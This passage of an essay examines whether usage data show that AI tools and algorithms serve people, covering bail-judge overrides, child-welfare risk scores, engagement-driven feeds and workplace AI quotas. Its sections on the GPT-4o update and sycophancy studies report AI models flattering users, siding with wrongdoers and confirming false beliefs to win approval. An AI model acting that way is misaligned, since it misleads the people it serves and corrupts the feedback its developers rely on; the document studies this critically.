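Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below any given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others were more selective. Angelova and colleagues estimated how misconduct changed as judges released a larger share of this group, and extended the trend to a judge who would release all of them.

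On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The estimates suggest that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. These are shares of judges, not of overrides, so even a judge who did worse overall will have made some good overrides.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants, so a manager looking at the logs could not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing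 a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

The conclusion holds only if the judges had no legitimate aim besides preventing misconduct, which the law in that city more or less guaranteed. Most jobs involve several legitimate aims. A consultant may reject an accurate sentence the tool wrote because the client would find it insulting, and anyone counting only errors would record this as a bad override.

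### Hotline staff who caught a faulty score

The best evidence on the other side comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to score the risk to each child from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of later being removed from home was 18 or more, an investigation was "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

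The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

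Staff took some account of the tool, but they chose when to follow it. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

Staff did even better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated the cases that should have been mandatory about as often when the displayed score was low as when it was high. In the 11 to 15 range, social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The recalculated score still comes from the algorithm,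 but the social workers' decisions are a partly separate check on whether the staff were right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who had always had a score might be worse at noticing when it was wrong. The study could not test these explanations because it analyzed unplanned events after they had happened.

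### Why overrides helped in one place and hurt in another

| | Hiring managers | Bail judges | Hotline staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool gave them | A green, yellow or red rating | A risk score and a recommendation | A risk score, sometimes with a "mandatory" flag |
| How often they departed from it | 22% of possible exceptions | 18% of cases | 34% of mandatory flags |
| What else they knew | Interviews and CVs | Notes on the defendant, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness | The call itself and the full records |
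| What researchers compared | Managers who made more and fewer exceptions | Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate | Decisions on right and wrong scores |
| Result | More exceptions went with worse hires | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm | Staff were more likely to reject a wrong flag |

The studies partly answer different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people were more likely to reject a score when it was wrong, while the other two teams asked whether people's overrides improved results overall. Both findings can be true of the same workplace. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and staff reject 40% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. They are better than chance at spotting mistakes, but 285 of the 305 outputs they reject are right. Their overrides would still be worthwhile if missing a mistake did far more harm than redoing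 good work.

The mistakes also differed in kind. A call worker who knows that a family has a long history with the county can see that a low score must be wrong. A judge can beat a working algorithm at predicting who will miss a court date only by weighing many small clues better than a formula based on thousands of past cases. People may be good at the first task and bad at the second. The consultancy should therefore pay more attention when consultants reject a draft that has the wrong client's figures in it than when they reject the agent's forecast of next year's sales.

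Extra information helps only if people use it well. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a short written report, and most would have done better to ignore the extra details in that report. The clinicians in Nairobi had the patient in front of them, yet often left valid alerts unresolved. Auditing a sample of the outputs people reject is one way to find out how well they use what they know.

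A lack of feedback may also be part of the explanation. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so a manager with a bad record might never have noticed it. A judge who detains someone cannot learn whether that person would have come to court. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turn out, or linking pay more closely to results. By contrast, a programmer who wrongly rejects a coding agent's bug report may find out when the program crashes.

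Incentives can also change how closely people follow a tool, even when its quality stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges saw recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if things go wrong. A consultant might likewise accept an agent's figure so they can point to it if a client complains, but reject it when theirs is the only name on the report.

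### What people say about not using AI

Surveys ask people directly why they avoid AI, though most ask about AI in general and not about any particular agent. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports the results of a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Among people whose employers provided AI tools, these were some of the reasons for using them rarely or never:

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
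|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worried about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The reasons non-users gave seem at first to support the view that avoidance is mostly about workers. The most common was that they preferred their current way of working, and more of them objected to AI on ethical grounds than thought it couldn't help them. An employer can't remove an ethical objection by improving the agent's drafts. The objection isn't a misjudgement of the tool either, since someone can think an agent works perfectly and still object to how its developer trained it.

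But the reasons overlap, and people could give more than one. Preferring one's current methods may be habit or a sensible conclusion from having tried AI. The non-users who think AI can't help may also be right about their own jobs. Kemp notes that current AI is less relevant to some occupations, and that leaders, who do more writing and planning at a desk, use it more. In organisations that provide AI, 67% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who managed nobody.

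Use also varied with how employers had introduced the tools. Among people who strongly agreed that AI fitted well with their existing systems, 88% were frequent users, compared with 55% of everyone else. Among those who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use, 78% were frequent users, compared with 44% of everyone else. These are correlations, and enthusiasts may judge both the tools and their managers more kindly. Still, if poor integration keeps people away, the workers are not at fault, because they are reacting to something their employer could fix.

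### Counting everyone who did one task by hand

The most widely reported figure on avoidance is much weaker evidence than it sounds. In WalkMe's survey, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, added these together and reported that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting the technology.

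However, HRreview's *Workers ‘ignore AI tools and stick with manual tasks’ despite heavy investment* makes clear that the 54% covers anyone who bypassed the tools at least once in the month. It would include a consultant who used an agent for 99 tasks and did the hundredth by hand. If every worker had 100 chances a month to use AI and chose independently each time, doing less than 1% of tasks by hand would be enough for 54% of them to bypass the tools at least once.

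Microsoft's dashboard has the opposite bias, because it counts someone as an active user after one action in 28 days. The same consultant could therefore appear in one company's figures as an adopter and in another's as someone who avoids AI. The employer couldn't tell from either figure whether the consultant was right to do that task by hand.

WalkMe sells adoption software, so it also has an interest in the result. Its chief executive said of the findings that "the problem is not AI's capability" and blamed lack of trust and unclear rules. That might be true, but a count of bypassed tools cannot show it, because people bypass both good and bad tools. The survey also found that nearly half of workers had used AI tools their employer had not approved, so many of those who bypassed the official tools may have had no objection to AI itself.

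### When a worker has reason to fear a good tool

Some workers may avoid an agent because they think it works. A consultant who expects the firm to cut staff once the agent can write reports has a reason to hope it fails, and that reason gets stronger as the agent's drafts improve. This differs from algorithm aversion because the consultant may have judged the agent's abilities correctly.

Whether a worker gains by refusing to use the agent depends on how much their own use affects their chance of losing their job. Suppose the agent saves a consultant time worth $3,000 a year to them, and losing the job would cost them $40,000 in earnings before they found another. If using the agent raises their chance of losing the job that year by more than 7.5 percentage points, they are better off not using it. In a firm of thousands, one person's use will hardly affect whether management cuts jobs,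 and refusing may only make that person more likely to be let go. But a consultant in a team of five that is testing the agent for the whole firm could affect the decision a great deal.

Employers have given workers some reason to fear losing their jobs to AI. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports a survey of 2,400 people, half of them senior executives, by the research firm Workplace Intelligence and Writer, a company that sells AI agents. Among the executives, 69% said they were planning layoffs related to AI, and 60% were considering dismissing employees who refused to adopt it. Because refusal is also risky, some workers may pretend to use the tools.

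The same survey found that 29% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, rising to 44% among the youngest workers. Its very broad definition of sabotage includes refusing to use AI and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also putting company information into public AI tools and using unapproved tools. So some of these employees are keen users of AI. Only 30% of those who admitted to sabotage said they feared that AI would take their job, or about 9% of all employees surveyed. Others may have had the same fear but not admitted to sabotage, or not wanted to disclose the fear in a survey.

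When workers avoid an agent mainly because they fear it will replace them, their avoidance can be evidence that it works well. Suppose staff resist 40% of the agents that are good enough to replace them and 20% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so resistance should lower the probability that an agent is bad from 50% to 33%. In most offices, some people will also avoid the agent because its work is poor, which pushes the ratio back up. An employer who sees only how many people avoid the agent can't tell which effect is larger, and staff who fear for their jobs have little reason to say why they avoid it.

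Even in that case, the workers might be right about whether the agent serves them. If it writes excellent reports and the firm then dismisses the consultants who used to write them, the clients and owners gain, but the consultants who refused to use it understood their own interests.

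## The case that high use can hide poor service

Suppose the consultants start asking the drafting agent what it thinks of their own reports, and it praises nearly all of them. The consultants enjoy the praise and ask more often. Nobody makes them do it, and they would tell a survey they were satisfied. The usage figures rise every month while weak reports go out to clients. People who worry about such cases doubt that usage is good evidence just because it is freely chosen. Most of their evidence comes from social media and from chatbots that people use in their private lives.

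### How feeds came to maximise engagement

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Its operator has far more material than anyone could look at and almost no direct information about how much good any of it does, but it has a record of every click. It can therefore rank items by an engagement metric, a measure of behaviour such as clicks or time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

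A platform that takes engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it is applying revealed preference on a large scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this method can fail users even if the platform cares only about their welfare. They give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

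### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. A user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control of when to stop:

- The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested. Each item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q.
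- The impulsive self finds any given item irresistible with probability p. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".
- The reflective self decides whether to open the platform at all. It knows about the impulsive self, and opens the platform only if it expects to gain overall.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self loses interest, and each item in it is worth v − W on average. In the second, the impulsive self keeps going, and each item costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases together gives:

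expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the reflective self stays interested for ten items on average. The platform then tries out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
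| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions get 40% longer and the benefit falls by 80%. At 0.9 a visit would leave the user worse off by 4, so the user stops coming. Operators who saw only session lengths would think their platform kept improving until its users suddenly quit.

Session lengths could also have risen because the platform offered content that held the reflective self's interest for 14 items, with no moreishness. The user would still have viewed 14 items but would have gained 7. The two cases can't be distinguished by session length alone.

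Engagement can mislead even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose a series teaches something in four short videos, each worth 3 to the user. Subtracting 1 per video for the user's time leaves a gain of 2 × 4 = 8. A padded version takes ten videos worth 1.5 each, for a gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The worse series gets two and a half times the engagement. This problem is probably more relevant to workplace agents than impulsive use is, because agents that need more rounds of correction log more activity.

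Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a result in favour of engagement metrics. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit. Users in the model also never visit when they expect a net loss, which fits Seddon's claim that voluntary use shows net benefits above zero.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data on real users. It assumes that people correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit, and that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. The second assumption may be wrong, since someone who says they should watch fewer football clips may simply like them.

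### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had ranked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed together in random order.

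The tweets that Twitter ranked highly expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24), and people felt worse about those opponents after reading them (by 0.17). Both sets reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so that choice alone can't explain the differences.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated Twitter's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The recent tweets should be very easy to beat, because sorting by time ignores what people like. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking increased use but barely increased how much people said they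 wanted what they saw.

That falls well short of showing that the ranking harmed its users, who slightly preferred it overall. Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to considered interest. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's survey answers, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

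The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so we can't tell from the study whether people would be better off after a year with a different feed.

### Using something you wish nobody had

People can also be stuck with a product they understand perfectly well. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that many active users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer those platforms not to exist. The 2023 draft of the paper gives the details. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 American college students and asked them to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, under different conditions:

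| What would happen | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | Would want $59 | Would want $47 |
| The student deactivates, and so do all participating students at their university | Would want $40 | Would want $36 |
| The student chooses whether everyone, including them, deactivates | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

These are averages. In the third case, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were better off without the platform. The students' choices could have real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. For Instagram, students thought the chance of this was about 45%.

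The $59 a month from the first question measures how much worse it is for users to be off TikTok while everyone else is on it, not what TikTok is worth to them. Asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where one person's use does little harm to people who don't have the app. Students wanted to keep those apps even when the choice covered everyone.

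Nobody seems to have measured whether workplace tools can trap people like this, but a hypothetical case shows how one could. Suppose the consultancy ranks its staff against each other for bonuses. Using the agent costs each consultant $50 a month more in checking and rewriting than it saves, but it makes their output look more impressive, and anyone who was the only one without it would lose $200 in expected bonus. Every consultant will therefore use it, which leaves the rankings unchanged and each of them $50 a month worse off than if nobody had it. They would vote to remove it for everyone, even though none of them would give it up alone.

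A trap forms only if other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain. This can happen when workers compete for bonuses, or when colleagues use agents to write emails so long that nobody can keep up without an agent to summarise them. An agent that saves a consultant an hour of formatting is more like a map app, which doesn't make life worse for people who don't use it. A trap for the staff could still be good for clients if the reports are actually better and don't just look better.

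### How platforms can reply

One reply is that many platforms survey their users as well as tracking engagement, though surveys produce far less data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using survey answers to check where engagement and satisfaction rise together, and relying on engagement only there.

In the example above with p at 0.8, users whose sessions last 30 items gain about 4.4 on average, while those whose sessions last ten lose about 0.3. The longest sessions tend to be those in which the reflective self stayed interested. In a survey, people who stayed for 30 items would therefore appear happier than people who stayed for ten, even though making the content more moreish had cut the average benefit from 5 to 1. A platform would learn more by asking whether users became happier after a change that lengthened their sessions than by comparing users who had long and short sessions.

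Platforms can also look at whether people come back over months. In the two-selves model, this is better evidence than session length because the reflective self decides whether to return. Suppose the user is busy on half of all days, and W is 1.2 on those days instead of 1. With p at 0.8, a visit on a busy day would leave the user worse off, so they view 14 items on quiet days and none on busy ones, an average of 7. With p at 0.5, a visit is worthwhile on both kinds of day, and they view 11 items every day. The feed with p at 0.8 would therefore get more views in a test on a single quiet day, but the feed with p at 0.5 would get more over a month. Since a feed that gets less use per visit can get more use over time, a platform that measures long-term use has a selfish reason to treat its users better.

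It is uncertain how far relying on retention protects real users. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranking to make people happier and less angry, because they theorized that platforms select for whatever brings people back and that pleasant feelings do. In fact, people felt slightly happier reading the ranked tweets (0.12 standard deviations) but also angrier (0.27). Retention offers no protection against a collective trap, since the students who wished TikTok did not exist were still using it.

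### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, although it had done well in tests with users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with people at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

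OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But in its early assessment, the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

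Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

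In this case, favourable user data clearly led a company to release something it soon regretted. It is less clear that users were fooled for long. User feedback helped change OpenAI's mind over that weekend, and The Decoder reported the company as saying that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions, which led to dissatisfaction over time. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the first users preferred the update or whether they would have tired of it on their own.

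### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how people react to sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, were sycophantic. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

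The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or condemn what the person had done.

People whose chatbot endorsed them were more convinced afterwards that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "honest". In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that people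 were about equally likely to mention objectivity whichever chatbot they had talked to.

If staff feel the same way about workplace agents, a flattering agent would do better than an honest one on satisfaction scores and probably on return visits. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to come back, not whether they did. They also compared two extremes. According to the preprint, the critical chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done.

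Some of the 800 people had presumably behaved well, and for them the critical chatbot was the inaccurate one. So the live experiment shows that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to accuracy. The experiments with imagined disputes come closer to showing that, because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict and people still preferred the supportive one. None of the experiments included a chatbot that gave a balanced answer, and people might have responded much better to tactful criticism.

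### High ratings for conversations that weaken judgement

The largest study of how people rate such conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. The researchers used a language model to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, make their value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's theory that someone was persecuting them, or write messages to a partner that the user sent word for word.

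Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from ordinary users. The most common kind, which risked distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

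The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted value judgements that were not theirs, gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Many who had sent messages written by the chatbot said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept giving high ratings, presumably because they still thought it was true. The ratings therefore reflected only the harms that users had noticed.

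Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of conversations are harmful in this way, and that users give a thumbs-up to 77% of those and 70% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a thumbs-up raises the probability that a conversation was harmful from 1% to about 1.1%. Nearly all the conversations people like are still fine, but a company that looked for this problem among low-rated conversations would find it slightly less often than if it picked conversations at random.

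The people who click on ratings may not be typical, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer. High ratings also do not necessarily make models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour. Developers use such models in training to predict which answers people will favour. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were. Anthropic had trained that preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so its scores did not simply reflect users' clicks.

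### Where the comparison with work fails

Most of this evidence concerns private life, where it is often hard to say what a good answer would have been. Cheng and colleagues point out that there is usually no outside fact that could confirm or refute a chatbot's verdict on someone's behaviour. Much of what people do at work is easier to check. For example, whether a total in a client's accounts is correct does not depend on how politely the agent presents it.

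The Claude data seem to support this distinction. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the share of conversations that risked weakening someone's judgement at about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle, 1.2% for business and finance, and close to zero for software development. However, the software figure is low partly because the researchers first filtered out purely technical conversations, such as coding help, to which they thought the problem hardly applied. The categories also concern beliefs and values, so a conversation that left a consultant with a badly structured spreadsheet would not count.

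Consultants are probably also less tempted to keep generating reports than people are to keep scrolling. Padding is a more serious risk, especially if the vendor or the employer rewards activity, as Microsoft's "power user" label does. Consultants might not notice the wasted time, just as the programmers in METR's earlier trial did not notice that AI had slowed them down.

Some work is more like asking for advice about a quarrel. A consultant may ask an agent whether an argument is persuasive, whether a client's complaint is fair, or whether a junior colleague deserves a poor review. The consultant has a reason to want a particular answer, and may not find out for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong. Under these conditions, people in the experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

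The same level of use can therefore be evidence of good service on one task and poor service on another. When the task is checking figures, mistakes come to light, so an agent that keeps its users for a year is probably accurate. When the task is judging the consultants' own drafts, flattery may keep users better than honesty does. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of flattering agents and 60% of honest ones keep their users, lasting use raises the probability that an agent is a flatterer from 50% to 60%. An employer whose dashboard combines the two tasks could not tell which one was keeping people using the agent.

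## Whether workers are free to refuse

In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began tracking how often its senior staff logged in to its AI tools. An internal email, which Jordamøn (2026) quotes from the Financial Times, told them that use would be "a visible input to talent discussions" during the summer's promotions. After that, the records of a manager who logged in every week would look the same whether the manager found the tools useful or just wanted the promotion.

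Voluntariness is the degree to which workers can decline a tool without penalty and have a workable alternative. If a consultant uses the agent when she could write the report by hand without penalty, she shows that she prefers the agent to writing by hand. If she would lose a promotion by refusing, her use shows only that she would rather use the agent than lose the promotion.

### How employers and colleagues limit the choice

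Pressure to use an agent comes in several forms, and reluctant workers can respond to each without changing how they really work:

| Pressure | What happens | What a reluctant worker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate | The employer requires some use, such as once a day | Open the agent once a day and work as before |
| Target | The employer sets an amount, such as 200 requests a month | Reach the number and stop |
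| Social pressure | Colleagues and managers can see who uses the agent least | Stay close to everyone else's figures |
| Removal of alternatives | The employer withdraws the old way of doing the work | Use the agent for everything, or find a workaround |
| Default | The agent runs unless the worker turns it off | Leave it running and ignore the output |

Jordamøn reports that Jack Dorsey, the head of Block, which runs the payment service Square, formally required all employees to use generative AI daily and made this part of their performance evaluations.

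Employers can remove alternatives without meaning to pressure anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. After that, a single employee can't easily go back to the old method, even if the new one suits them badly.

Usage figures can be least informative when an agent runs by default. If the consultancy's agent drafted every report overnight, the log would show 100% use even though no consultant had chosen it. An employer would learn more from the consultants who made the effort to turn it off.

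In information-systems research that long predates AI agents, Seddon's argument that use can indicate benefit applied only to voluntary use. But some measures of compulsory use can still be informative. The accounting students in Burton-Jones and Straub's experiment all had to use a spreadsheet, and how they used it predicted their scores better than how long they spent on it. So when an agent is compulsory, an employer can probably learn more from what people ask it to do than from how often they ask.

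### Token rankings and Goodhart's law

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, Wilkins recounts a Financial Times report that the company set targets for individual employees and ranked them by how many tokens they consumed. Staff told the newspaper that some people were running MeshClaw, Amazon's in-house agent, on needless or personal tasks to raise their counts. Amazon responded that thousands of its employees automate repetitive tasks each day. Both accounts could be true, and token counts don't separate the two kinds of use.

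Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several worried managers were watching the counts anyway. Their worry matters even if it was mistaken, because people respond to the penalties they expect.

Roytburg connects the padding to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. A developer who gets no credit for using tokens will mostly use them for work, so the token count roughly tracks how much work the agent is doing. If the employer starts to reward high counts, the developer can easily raise the count by giving the agent pointless tasks. The count can then double without any more useful work getting done.

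A ranking can have this effect even if the employer didn't create it. At Meta, an employee independently built a leaderboard that covered the company's 85,000 or so workers and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). That averages about 700 million tokens per worker. The top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average, so the total is weak evidence of what a typical employee did.

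The leaderboard closed two days after The Information, a news site, reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down without the company asking. But Gergely says in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta abolished it after a backlash. Engineers at Meta told him that people near the top of the leaderboard had produced throwaway work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy spending on tokens. He said his best engineer uses tokens worth as much as their salary and is five to ten times more productive as a result. But one productive heavy user doesn't show that other heavy users are productive, especially once people are competing for titles.

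Gergely also spoke to an engineer at Microsoft who inflated their count to avoid appearing to use too little AI. They asked the agent questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. They also had it build prototypes of features they never intended to work on. At Salesforce, one tool showed developers the minimum they should spend on AI, and another showed what their colleagues spent. Many aimed for slightly above the average, which would push the average up each month even if no one found AI more useful. These accounts come from a handful of engineers, so they are good evidence that padding happens but not of how common it is.

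Some companies have since changed course. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews. Employees asked whether the company wanted them to "use AI for AI's sake", according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said about a year later that the company had dropped the measure. He said that doing the job as well as possible matters most, and that Duolingo would not force people to use AI where it couldn't help.

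By August 2026, Accenture had reversed course and asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations because of the cost, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. If logins at Accenture rose in the spring and fell in the autumn, neither change would be much evidence of whether the tools were any good.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, kept its usage figures but renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete to top it. Its head of engineering also asks the heaviest users what they are doing with the tokens. Those questions make it riskier for workers to pad their usage, and they give the company information that the token count leaves out.

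### A quota of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on quotas comes from a Chinese medical-device company whose records include the text of every request. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's internal AI assistant, a chatbot that finds and combines company information and is simpler than an agent. The company gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff access to it in March 2025, and only 14.8% had tried it by the end of the month.

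The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a warning the first time, and repeated shortfalls could bring a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. Even with the threat of fines, only 59.1% had used the assistant at least once by the end of June.

After complaints that the quota took too much time, head office halved it in July. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as guidance, so they switched at different times and 15 of the 42 branches in the study kept the old quota for the rest of the year. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, behaviour under the two quotas looked like this:

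| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded the quota by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated, personal or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Under the higher quota, people also rushed to submit queries before the deadline. A working day early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7–8% for one of the last few days.

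Branches switched to the lower quota at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not yet. The lower quota cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. The remaining fall, in new work-related queries, was too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who saw only the total would have thought that staff were losing interest in the assistant, when they had mostly stopped padding their query counts.

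Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. The salespeople may have had more time for customers or used the assistant better, but the data can't separate these explanations. They also worked in only eight branches, though the result held when Gong and colleagues left out any one branch.

The 31% figure for padding may be too low, because the Microsoft engineer's questions about existing documentation would count as new and work-related, although their purpose was to raise a number. The figure could also be too high, because people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer. But repeated queries clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, which suggests that most were padding.

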